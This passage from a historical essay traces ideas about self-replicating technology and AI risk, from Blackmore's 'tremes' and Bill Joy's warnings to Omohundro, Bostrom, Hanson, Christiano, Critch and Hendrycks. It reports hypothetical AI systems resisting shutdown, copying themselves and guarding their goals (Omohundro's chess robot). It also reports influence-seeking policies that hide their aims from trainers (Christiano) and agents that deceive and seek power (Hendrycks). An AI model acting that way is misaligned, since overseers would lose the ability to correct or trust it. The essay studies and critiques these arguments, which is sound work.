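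Digital copying solves much of the problem of fidelity. A forwarded email is identical to the original, and the phone that forwards it does not need to understand it or know any similar stories. A file also has a clear beginning and end, which makes the unit of copying easier to identify, although people may still copy a single sentence from it. But a perfect copier produces no new variants, as von Neumann's design implied. People who copied chain letters by hand changed them by accident, whereas an email changes only if a person or program rewrites it.

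### Blackmore's third replicator

Blackmore believes that computers have begun to rewrite information themselves. She first proposed the idea in a 2008 lecture, according to her page *Tremes*, and set it out more fully in *Temes* (Blackmore, 2010). In her account, genes were the first replicator and built animals. One of those animals, an ape, became good at imitation and so released a second replicator, memes, which drove the growth of the human brain. People then built machines that can copy information too. She wrote that humans are only "stepping stones from one replicator to the next". She called the information that machines store, copy, vary and select "temes", short for technological memes, and later changed the name to "tremes" because "temes" had caused confusion.

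Her conditions are that machines must do the copying, varying and selecting. In 2010 she granted that computers already copied superbly but that people still did most of the varying and selecting. She cited signs of change in programs that recombined old texts into new essays or poems, and in search engines, which assemble a new set of pages for each request. When a reader said that the internet had helped him find connections he could never have made before, she replied that he was still the one wanting and choosing the information. She told him that the crucial step would come when artificial systems did similar searches for their own purposes.

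The chain message did not meet these conditions in 2010, because people rewrote it and decided whether to send it on. If a spammer's software writes thousands of versions and a mail filter deletes most of them, machines do some of the varying and selecting. But the spammer can still stop, and whether he does depends on how much money human readers send him. Blackmore's conditions would be fully met if programs rewrote the message and other programs read it and passed it on, whether or not any person wanted them to.

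A report of one of her talks, the Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes*, claims that machines now meet the conditions, but its examples do not show this. Amazon's and Google's software selects advertisements based on what customers have looked at before, so people's choices still guide the selection. The report also mentions Facebook robots that developed their own language. This is an example of variation, but the report gives no evidence that the language spread further.

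A computer virus is a better candidate, because it spreads against its victims' wishes. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, counts it as a lineage in the full Darwinian sense, but he expects such a lineage to end soon unless the virus can change its copies. His definition is very broad, though, and also covers pebbles that knock other pebbles in the same direction.

In *The Next Replicator*, Blackmore (2015) compares people to mitochondria, which were once independent cells and now supply energy inside larger ones. She does not think people can make the new machines look after them, and expects people to give up their independence for what the machines offer. This is closer to Forster's story of comfort than to Butler's argument from competition. In *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, she expects AI to develop through the evolution of the third replicator,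 rather than through clever people designing better and better machines until they reach a singularity. In her 2024 chapter, she cites the growth of AI, and of systems that communicate without human involvement, as evidence that tremes are escaping human control, and concludes that nobody can now stop the process.

The philosopher John Wilkins, a former enthusiast for memes, had already objected to her theory in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009). He argued that "replicator" is an abstraction from genetics and that she treats it as if it could make things happen. This is a fair criticism of her 2015 essay, which calls the self-propagation of information the "ultimate motivation" behind computers and phones, even though information has no motives. Phones spread because companies make them and people buy them, and an account of their spread has to include both.

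Her claim that people cannot stop the process is also too strong. She told one reader, "You cannot gain control over a vast dynamic process from the inside." But people eradicated the smallpox virus, a replicator that lived inside human bodies. They have not eradicated influenza, so success is far from certain. It depends on the replicator and on how much effort people make.

Another possibility is that AI only gives memes a new vehicle. Digi24's *Extratereștrii nu au venit de nicăieri. Au crescut din noi* (2026), a Romanian opinion column, describes AI as a new brain for old memes. Dawkins's remarks in Seoul fit this view better than they fit Blackmore's. Thu Vân reports that he said AI and the internet help memes mutate and spread, and that AI might carry on human culture after people are extinct. In that case, the replicators that outlived humanity would have started with humans.

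Choosing between these views requires identifying which information in an AI system is the replicator. It might be the model's internal numbers, which companies copy exactly and change on purpose, or the text that models write, some of which is used to train later models. A phrase that models tend to produce, and that survives filtering, could therefore become more common from one generation of models to the next without any person preferring it. Researchers could search for and count such phrases, and a clear case would be better evidence for a third replicator than search results or advertisements.

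## Fears of dependence and self-replicating technology around 2000

Blackmore's replicators are texts and files, but around 2000 a much larger public began to worry about machines that might copy themselves using soil, air and living things as raw material. The American computer scientist Bill Joy combined this worry with an older one in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for *Wired*. Joy was himself a technologist who had co-founded Sun Microsystems and helped develop the Unix operating system and the Java language.

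Joy shared the older worry that people would rely on intelligent machines too heavily to reject any of their decisions. He also feared that self-replicating machines would escape and destroy life on Earth. Dependence grows out of choices that make people better off at the time, so almost everyone has a reason to continue. Everyone would want to stop a runaway replicator, since it would benefit nobody, but there might not be time.

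### Drifting into dependence

Joy's alarm began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kurzweil predicted that people would come close to immortality by merging with robotic technology. Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kurzweil did not name Kaczynski as its author until the next page.

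Kaczynski, a former mathematician, attacked people with home-made bombs for 17 years. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* recounts that he murdered computer store owner Hugh Scrutton, advertising executive Thomas Mosser and timber lobbyist Gilbert Murray, and injured 23 others. The injured included Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. The Washington Post (1995), acting with *The New York Times*, printed the manifesto to try to end the attacks, and Kaczynski's brother recognised the author. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning" of the passage about machines.

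In that passage, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. He expects people to let the machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions turn out better. Meanwhile, society becomes so complicated that nobody can make the decisions that keep it running. The machines are then in effective control, although people did not knowingly hand over power and the machines did not seize it. People depend on the machines so completely that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

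This could happen to an electricity grid without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose a program balances supply and demand with fewer blackouts than the engineers had. The company would be foolish to overrule it, so it stops training engineers to do the job by hand. It also connects thousands of batteries and solar panels that only the program can coordinate. Twenty years later, the engineers who remember the old method have retired, and that method could no longer run the expanded grid.

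Butler's professor had argued that a population that relied on steam to feed itself could not suddenly give it up. Kaczynski added that people may come to depend on machines for judgement as well as labour. This dependence would be harder to escape, because people need judgement to plan a way out.

His point about the off switch is weaker than it seems. The grid company could replace its program with a different one, even if switching off every machine at once might well be suicidal. It can notice a blackout without understanding each of the program's decisions. People already judge pilots and surgeons largely by results. This works much less well if a bad decision takes decades to show, or if all the available programs share the same fault.

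Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control of the machines. He thought a small elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, while a kind one would look after them and provide wholesome hobbies, much as owners keep domestic animals. Kaczynski gave this elite the role of owner that Butler's letter had given to machines. This part of his argument assumes only that machines make most workers unnecessary, even if they never make an important decision.

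He proposed destroying the industrial system in every country, including its factories and technical books. He admitted that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world could not feed its population without advanced technology, but argued that a later collapse would be worse. He also claimed that keeping some modern technology meant keeping most of it. A refrigerator, for example, needs factory-made parts and a power supply, which need other factories. This may be true of refrigerators, but it doesn't follow that a society with them must let machines govern it. Kurzweil replied that there were too many people, and too little nature left, for anyone to go back to living without modern technology.

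In *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), written in prison, Kaczynski argued that even a society that saw the danger of dependence could not hold back, because competition favours organisations and societies that pursue short-term advantage and ignore long-term harm. The manifesto's passage on dependence had given no reason. He imagined several rival kingdoms in a forest. Those that clear the most land can feed the most people and raise the largest armies, so they conquer any kingdom that spares its trees. Eventually only reckless kingdoms remain, and the loss of the forest ruins them all.

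This extends Butler's argument about competition between owners of machines to whole societies. The argument is serious, but it assumes that the kingdoms cannot make an agreement and enforce it. Governments sometimes do, as when they agreed, beginning in 1987, to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, although substitutes made this fairly cheap. Selection also has less effect when rivals are few and seldom destroy one another, because chance and the decisions of particular leaders then matter more.

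### Dyson's network and Warwick's robots

The historian George Dyson came closer to Butler's original subject in *Darwin among the Machines* (1997), which took its title from Butler's letter. Dyson argued that intelligence was evolving in the worldwide network of computers without anyone designing it. He drew on the work of Barricelli, who had made numbers evolve inside a single computer. In a network, programs could spread among millions of computers that people maintained for their own purposes, so Dyson's theory involves both replication and dependence.

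Joy quotes Dyson's 1997 remark that he was on the side of nature, but that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines". Natural selection has no side, however, and at the time people still chose most of the software they ran and paid for the electricity. Most programs therefore spread by a process closer to selective breeding than to natural selection.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made a blunter prediction in *March of the Machines*. He argued that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that machines would dominate humans for the same reason, perhaps by 2050. His own robots at the time were small wheeled vehicles that learned to avoid obstacles. Like Turing, he gave little argument for the step from greater intelligence to control. His comparison with animals also overlooks that humans design machines and could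 cut off their power, while animals had no such control over the first humans. In 1998 a doctor implanted a radio chip in Warwick's arm, and he came to favour merging with machines, as Kurzweil did.

### Grey goo and the arithmetic of doubling

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler did more than anyone else to make people afraid of runaway replicators, although he wanted to promote the technology behind them. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he proposed assemblers, machines small enough to build things by putting individual molecules in place. He hoped they would make almost anything cheaply, and a machine that could do so could also build copies of itself.

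*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces his estimate of how fast this might go. Drexler thought such a machine would need fewer than 150 million atoms, including a simple computer, but allowed a billion to be safe. If it put a million atoms in place each second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies make copies too, so the total doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours there are

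2^36 ≈ 68.7 billion.

A retelling in Compute! (1987), a magazine for home computer users, added that after a couple of days the replicators would outweigh the solar system. The arithmetic is correct, but the replicators would run out of materials long before then, and the doubling would have to stop. The early stages are more worrying, because someone who was not looking for the replicators might notice nothing until it was nearly too late. If the machines consisted mostly of carbon, all 68.7 billion would weigh about a milligram. A little over eight hours later, their total weight would reach a tonne.

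Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust within days. People who followed the subject called this the grey goo problem. Drexler explained that the replicators might displace everything else while being "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass", and that they need not be grey or gooey. They would not have to evolve to do this, since the first one might already be good enough.

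Joy took this danger more seriously in 2000 than Drexler had in 1986. He grouped nanotechnology, or engineering on this scale, with robotics and genetic engineering because all three might produce things that copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but "one bot can become many". He also feared that a small group might be able to make a replicator with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities.

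### Freitas's limits

Freitas (2000) published *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* that April, the same month as Joy's essay. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) He calculated how quickly such machines could eat all life on Earth. He estimated that the simplest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and take 100 seconds to copy itself. If unchecked, its descendants would consume the biosphere in about two hours.

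Several things would slow self-replicating machines. If they drifted on the wind from a single place, they would take about a month to cover the globe, though an attacker could cut this to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 sites. Living things contain little sulphur, and a shortage of it might slow some designs by a factor of up to 41.

Waste heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases 100 million joules. All living things weigh about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, so he put the heat from the last doubling at about 5 × 10^23 joules. The Earth can get rid of this only by radiating it into space, and a hotter planet radiates more. If its surface were 4°C warmer, the Earth could shed roughly 10^16 watts beyond what it must already shed from sunlight. The last doubling would therefore take at least

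(5 × 10^23) / 10^16 = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months.

Freitas rounded this to 20 months and thought that vigilant authorities would detect the warming in time. Faster replicators would raise the temperature more and be detected sooner. Replicators fast enough to finish the last doubling in about two weeks would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water.

This conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 100 million joules. Drexler had suggested that the waste could in theory be a thousand times smaller, which would shorten 19 months to about 14 hours. Freitas answered that nobody had a design anywhere near that efficient. He also described a less comforting case called "gray dust", in which airborne machines live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. These machines could go from blocking 1% of the sunlight to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours.

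Freitas's defence against the dust was a net of extremely fine carbon fibres around the whole planet. Microscopic robots, launched from a million sites, would carry it through the atmosphere in about a day. He argued that the robots could catch up with the dust because it would multiply much more slowly once it had darkened the sky. He may be right, but the plan requires the defenders to have mastered nanotechnology and stockpiled the robots before anyone releases the dust.

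The calculations are more reassuring about accidents than about attacks. Joy wrote that grey goo could result from "a simple laboratory accident", while Freitas thought that a machine able to eat the biosphere would need a long, deliberate effort. Freitas had the better argument, because even the fastest-growing bacteria, which copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, can digest only certain foods and need suitable temperatures. An engineer building such a machine would have to overcome all these restrictions at once, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

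### Factories without free replicators

By 2004 Drexler was arguing that nanotechnology did not need free-living replicators. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix, a researcher at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed a factory that would stay in one place and use molecular machinery to make products from materials that people supplied. It could make another factory but could not feed on natural resources or accumulate mutations.

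Production could still grow very fast. If each factory built another every day, one factory would become 1,024 in ten days. But people would have to supply each new factory with power and materials, so they could halt the growth by withholding either. As in *Erewhon*, people would remain part of the machines' reproductive system.

Drexler complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that talk of runaway machines had made rational public debate harder and distracted people from more serious matters, such as strategic competition. He had helped start that talk, but his correction was sound. He and Phoenix gave manufacturers a good reason not to build free replicators, since other machines would do the job better. They did not show that a malicious person could never build one, and they wanted governments to ban building them.

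### Relinquishment

Joy did not trust technical defences. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared it might attack the biosphere itself. He preferred relinquishment, in which people would agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies and to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. This was much milder than Butler's call to destroy every machine.

Joy cited as precedents the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 treaties that banned biological and chemical weapons. He wanted inspections, a code of ethics for scientists, and engineers brave enough to report violations. He admitted that inspecting companies would be harder than inspecting weapons laboratories, because companies have trade secrets and the same research has profitable uses. The 1972 treaty was also a weaker precedent than he suggested,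 because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle argue that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous. They expect attempts to block research to fail, and to slow down the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. If such attempts do fail, the harm to defence is plausible, since the people who obeyed a ban would be the ones most likely to work on defences. But a ban can be worth having even if it only delays the people who break it, and the length of the delay depends on how hard the technology is to build in secret. Phoenix and Drexler suggest that it should be possible to ban free replicators without giving up the factories.

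Relinquishment is much less suited to dependence than to self-replicating machines. People would lose little by giving up machines that eat forests, but the grid company in the earlier example would lose a program that prevents blackouts. If its competitors kept theirs, its customers might switch to them. Companies can still sometimes hold back, as some AI developers did in the pauses of 2026.

### Brown and Duguid's reply

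John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had left society out of his argument. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s had promised every home a small nuclear power plant, while pessimists had expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and international treaties slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable until consumers boycotted them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

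Brown and Duguid accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. Joy's argument had gone from molecules that copy themselves to a robot species, and from computer simulations of tiny machines to machines out of control. They pointed out that nobody had a detailed plan for getting from the simulations to a practical device. The criticism was fair, and it also applied to Drexler's early predictions.

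They also described predictions of disaster as "self-unfulfilling prophecies", because people who hear a warning can act on it. In their view, Joy's essay was itself one of the social forces he had overlooked. But a warning works this way only if people take it seriously, and readers who concluded that society would sort everything out might do nothing. People may also respond too late. The opposition to nuclear power that they cited was mostly to a technology whose dangers people could see, and it grew after accidents. A fast replicator might not leave time to learn from the first accident.

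Brown and Duguid's reply is also weak on dependence. They praised the PalmPilot, a pocket organiser, because it was so easy to use that owners could get help from one another. In this case, social forces spread the device instead of restraining it. People rarely organise protests against something they find useful and have learned to use from friends.

Brown and Duguid also thought worries about robots were premature because robots could not learn in any significant way. That was a reasonable description of most robots in 2000, but it offered little assurance about later ones. Machine learning has since removed much of that limitation.

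### Which fear lasted

Grey goo soon became a much less convincing prediction. Joy had thought a breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but more than 25 years later nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that can live on grass. Physics does not rule out such a machine, but engineers have found no practical way to build one and little reason to want one.

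The fear of dependence has lasted better because it requires no comparable breakthrough. People become dependent on a machine once it makes somewhat better or cheaper decisions than they did and they lose the ability to take over again. A society could become dependent in this way one task at a time, long before machines reached the point Kaczynski assumed, where they were better at everything.

The fear of replication also survived, though in a form that Joy had thought relatively harmless. Joy, who had spent much of his career on computer networks, wrote that uncontrolled copying there could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. He expected the serious damage to come from replicators in the physical world. But a program can spread among existing computers without a molecular assembler, and it can do more physical damage as people rely more on those computers to run hospitals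 and power stations.

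## Why AI risk researchers turned from selection to design

Most people who began researching AI risk between about 2000 and 2018 paid little attention to natural selection, even though programs that spread among computers seem like obvious candidates for it. They asked what a single very capable machine would try to do, and how its designers could make it try to do something good. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion had already suggested this focus, because a machine that can improve itself doesn't need descendants to become more capable.

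### Yudkowsky's conditions for evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most careful case against expecting machines to evolve. The computer scientist Perry Metzger had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger argued that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, asked how much selection pressure there would be. He used an equation named after the geneticist George Price:

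change in the average of a trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness.

Relative fitness is the number of copies an individual leaves, divided by the average number. Of the two machine designs, one grows by 10% a year and the other by 5%. If each machine scores 1 for the fast design and 0 for the slow one, the average score is the fast design's share. When half the machines are fast, the covariance between score and relative fitness is about 0.012, so the share rises by 1.2 percentage points in a year. When only 1% are fast, it rises by about 0.05 points.

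A complex organ such as an eye needs many changes of this kind, each building on earlier ones. Yudkowsky noted that a gene with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and that it takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Animals can accumulate such changes because they copy DNA with roughly one error per 100 million letters, so an advantage can last for millions of generations.

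Corporations compete and sometimes spin off new companies, but a new company cannot copy its parent's chief executive and resembles the parent only loosely. If the resemblance disappears after four generations, the effects of selection cannot accumulate for longer than that. Yudkowsky concluded that people design the complicated features of companies, and bankruptcy only weeds out some of the results. A reader, George Weinberg, replied that companies copy each other's successful ideas without having offspring at all. This is a good point, because the business practices themselves could then evolve. Another reader answered that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control after half a century of promotion, so such copying may be slow.

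The opposite problem with tiny self-copying machines is that they might copy themselves too well. Their builders could encrypt the instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all the rest, which would do what Edward Moore wanted for his artificial plants. Yudkowsky then supposed that a fault in assembly was passed on anyway, and cut the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The population would have to double 100 million times before the ratio of faulty machines to the others doubled. But about 270 doublings would produce more machines than there are atoms in the visible universe, so grey goo would run out of matter long before it evolved into anything else.

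The argument is convincing about complex adaptations, but a simple change can do great harm. A third reader imagined tiny robots that keep replicating until a separate circuit stops them. If that circuit were missing from one robot's instructions, its descendants could multiply without limit after a single step of selection. Yudkowsky's conditions also fit software better than companies or encrypted machines, because computers can copy a program exactly and very often, and a programmer can change it at any time.

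In "Optimization and the Singularity" (2008), Yudkowsky gave another reason to discount selection among programs. Natural selection finds good designs slowly and without foresight. Human engineers are much faster, but they cannot redesign their own brains. An AI that could rewrite the program it designs with would not need to wait for useful copying errors.

### Self-preservation without selection

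In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Animals avoid death because those that did not avoid it left fewer descendants. By his argument, a machine with no such ancestry would also try to avoid being switched off.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008, uses the example of a robot built to play chess. Suppose it wins one game an hour and could run for another 1,000 hours. If its owner unplugs it after ten, it misses 990 wins. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to stop him, although nobody designed it to protect itself. It also has reasons to copy itself to other machines, acquire resources, and guard its goal against change, since a later version that preferred checkers would win fewer chess games. Omohundro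 compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro did see a role for evolution, which makes creatures more rational because rivals exploit their mistakes, as markets also do. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets and never be better off. But rivals punish only the mistakes they have found. He expected a self-improving AI to look for all its own weaknesses and remove them before anyone could exploit them, unless that took too many resources, and so to get the benefits of a long evolutionary struggle without going through one.

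Staying switched on is, in Arthur Samuel's terms, a "subsidiary intention" of almost any aim. But the argument works only for a machine that takes the wider world into account when it chooses what to do, which Samuel's checkers program did not. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) takes Omohundro to be describing existing kinds of AI. Omohundro invited that reading by including every system discussed at the conference, although his paper is about sufficiently advanced systems.

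He also relied on a theorem that an agent nobody can exploit must act as if it were maximising some consistent measure of value. The theorem does not specify what the agent values, which could include stopping when told to. Building a machine that reliably has that value is difficult, so researchers had enough to work on without considering populations of machines.

### Contraception and gradient descent

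The same researchers often used evolution differently, as an analogy for how a machine might come to have the wrong goals. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants. The people it produced want sex, affection and sweet food, which used to lead to descendants, but they do not want as many descendants as possible. Once contraception was available, many people used it to have sex without having children.

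Engineers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. An adjustment that works stays in place, regardless of why it works. Suppose a program learns to find its way out of mazes in which the exit is always green. It might learn to look for exits or for green things, and its trainers could not tell which until they tried it in a maze with a red exit. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues used the term "inner alignment" for the task of making the goal a system learns match the goal it was trained for.

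The analogy between evolution and training applies to a single model, which need not evolve or reproduce, and its trainers choose the standard of success, as breeders do. Unlike random mutation, gradient descent calculates which way to change each number in the model. Trainers can also change the training if they notice a bad habit. Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that training an AI is more like a person's own learning than like evolution, because evolution set up the brain's learning rules rather than what people learn with them.

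People's use of contraception is still real evidence that selecting for one thing can produce minds that want another, but a single example can't show how often this would happen under gradient descent.

### Bostrom's two bad outcomes

A few writers continued to use selection to forecast the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published "The Future of Human Evolution" in 2004. He argued that evolution need not lead to anything people value, and described two ways competition among uploaded minds might destroy what people value.

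In one scenario, minds pay outside programs to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually all their thinking. Each purchase makes a mind more competitive, but the programs are not conscious, and in the end nobody is left to benefit from their work. This is George Eliot's planet of unconscious machines, except that people create it through their own purchases. In the other, minds remain conscious but give up everything that is not economically productive. Music, jokes and dancing may have spread among humans partly because they displayed health and intelligence to others. If uploaded minds could prove their abilities more easily, those that worked without a break would displace those with hobbies.

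Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a universal moral code, if its followers enforce it well enough. A singleton could change which traits lead to reproduction, for example by taxing the minds that never stop working. If only one country did this, its rivals would overtake it.

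In effect, a singleton would turn natural selection back into breeding, which would be an improvement only if the breeder were good. Bostrom acknowledged that a bad singleton would have no rivals to overtake it, that its people would have nowhere to flee, and that it might last forever. He still thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human societies had already grown from bands to nation states and international organisations. That trend is some evidence for his view, but rivalry with outsiders drove much of the growth, and the last step to a singleton would have to happen without outsiders.

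### Hanson's emulations and Alexander's Moloch

The economist Robin Hanson worked out in most detail how uploaded minds, which he called emulations or "ems", would compete. Copying a worker costs only the hardware to run the copy. If workers earn more than that, someone can profit by making another, and this continues until wages fall to the cost of the hardware. The minds that do the most work for the least money become common.

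Hanson thought that subsistence incomes would eventually return even without uploading. In a passage reprinted in *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze*, he calculates that income doubling every century would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, while the reachable part of the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Income therefore can't keep doubling, and population can outgrow it. Rich people now have few children, but he points out that groups such as the Hutterites and Mormons grow much faster than their neighbours. If a group makes up one person in a thousand and grows by 3% a year while everyone else's numbers stay level, it will be half the population in about 234 years. So on Hanson's view, contraception holds back natural selection only temporarily. His prediction depends on children keeping their parents' habits, which they often don't.

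Groups of ems could make inheritance more reliable. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested that an employer could test a saved mind exhaustively and then run many copies whose loyalties were known. The copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience changed their values. Members of a group would then vary little, and selection would act mainly between groups.

This future did not horrify Hanson, who thought ems might find their lives well worth living. Bostrom's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), also warns readers not to assume that an em would hate a life of constant work just because they would hate it themselves.

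The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought the argument to a wider audience in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which named the problem after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so no farm earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone uses one, each farmer makes $700. But a farmer who disconnects his filter makes $999, while the others make $699. They follow his example until nobody makes anything, although every farmer would have preferred that they all keep their filters.

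Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and argues that niceness might win if they were only 95% selfish. If that means a farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, it would not save the lake. Disconnecting his filter gains him $299 and costs the other farmers $999, so he would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents to keep it connected. But real farmers can also sue one another or vote for an inspector. Alexander granted that coordination can stop such traps, but worried that new technology would make them stronger.

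Alexander's solution was a "Gardener", a superintelligence that looks after human values and is powerful enough to end the competition. This is the same idea as Bostrom's singleton. Although Alexander took selection very seriously, his solution led back to Yudkowsky's problem of how to design one machine with the right goals.

### The assumption of a single leader

*Superintelligence* considers both kinds of danger but gives one much more weight. Bostrom argued that the number of powerful AIs would depend largely on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead. If the transition takes a week, the leader finishes before anyone else has started and can use its advantage to form a singleton. If it takes thirty years, its rivals go through it at almost the same time. Bostrom thought a quick transition more likely, so he spent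 most of the book on a single superintelligence and how to control it. He gave one chapter to worlds with many AIs, where his two outcomes from 2004 reappear. He thought even such a world might later come under one power.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this assumption in 2008, in a series of blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that one project might find a few crucial insights and improve its AI so fast that nobody could catch up. He pointed out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small improvements, which firms sell to one another or copy, so a leader rarely gets far ahead. Neither had evidence from AI itself that could settle the matter.

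The turn away from selection depended on Yudkowsky being right about this. If a single AI suppresses all rivals, selection has no population to act on, and only that AI's goals matter. If Hanson was right, there would be many AI systems at once, and users and companies would copy some more than others. Selection would continue even if good designers supplied better variants. The variants that competed best would spread, whether or not their designers thought them the safest.

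In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) warned that AIs free to ignore human life and property might outcompete AIs that protected people. He compared the less constrained AIs to Spiegelman's RNA, which in some experiments lost most of its length because shorter strands copied faster. Andrew Critch and Dan Hendrycks, who later brought selection back into the study of AI risk, also started from a world of many competing systems.

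The assumption could also fail after one project had won. A leading AI might run millions of copies of itself and let them learn from different work. Unless it could keep their goals the same, the copies would become a varied population.

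## Who controls machine reproduction: the dispute since 2019

Several companies now sell AI models of similar ability, and anyone can download and alter some others. This looks more like the many competing systems Hanson expected than like Yudkowsky's single leader. Since 2019 some researchers have therefore gone back to asking which systems competition will favour. People still make most of the decisions about which models to train, copy and switch off. Researchers disagree about whether this gives people the control a farmer has over a herd, and whether they will keep it.

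### What competition might favour

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described selection within the training of a single model in his 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like". The variants are policies, or ways of behaving that a model might learn. Training tries out a vast number of policies and adjusts the model's internal numbers to keep whatever scored well. The trainers choose how to score the policies, but a policy that sought influence for its own ends and understood its situation would score well too, because pleasing the trainers is a good way to gain influence.

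Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such a policy. He thought people could suppress influence-seeking only if they understood more than the policies did. Otherwise they would remove the clumsy policies and keep the ones that hid their aims.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, looked for selection among companies instead. In "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), the variants are ways of running a firm. Other firms inherit them by copying successful tools and practices, and the market selects among them. In his story, companies that automate their management make decisions faster and win business from those that don't. They trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that can supply its own materials, power and machinery. The web uses up things people need, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time people are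 sure of this, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them.

No firm controls the production web. If one holds back, another takes its place, so it matters little which AI systems are involved or how well each obeys its owner. This closely resembles the argument about competition in *Erewhon*. Butler's professor had also described machinery as a society that reproduces collectively, but his society still needed miners and engineers, whereas Critch imagined one that had automated their work too.

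Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this reasoning to governments and culture in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argued that states and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Firms, policies and cultural products vary and compete for money, power and attention, and the successful ones persist through imitation and established institutions. If AI does the work, institutions that give less weight to people may gain an advantage. Selection is only one part of their argument, which does not require any AI to seek power.

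Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave the most openly Darwinian version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He applied Lewontin's three conditions to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He expected many agents rather than one because abilities would probably improve gradually, users would want specialists, and a group of models usually makes fewer mistakes than a single model. These agents would vary in their goals, their planning skill and the limits their owners set.

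AI systems would inherit traits when developers customised an older model, or when one agent imitated or designed another. Even when engineers train a model from scratch, they often reuse earlier designs and data. Customers, companies and armies would select among these systems by using more of whatever worked.

Butler had argued that competition forces owners to accept more capable machines, and Hendrycks added that it might also force them to accept less scrupulous ones. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents can do everything the first company's agents can, and can also break the law when that helps. Hendrycks expected the rival's agents to do better on the whole, so other companies would adopt similar ones even if nobody wanted lawless machines. Over many generations, he thought, the agents that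 spread would deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. They might also design their own successors, and people would then lose influence over later generations.

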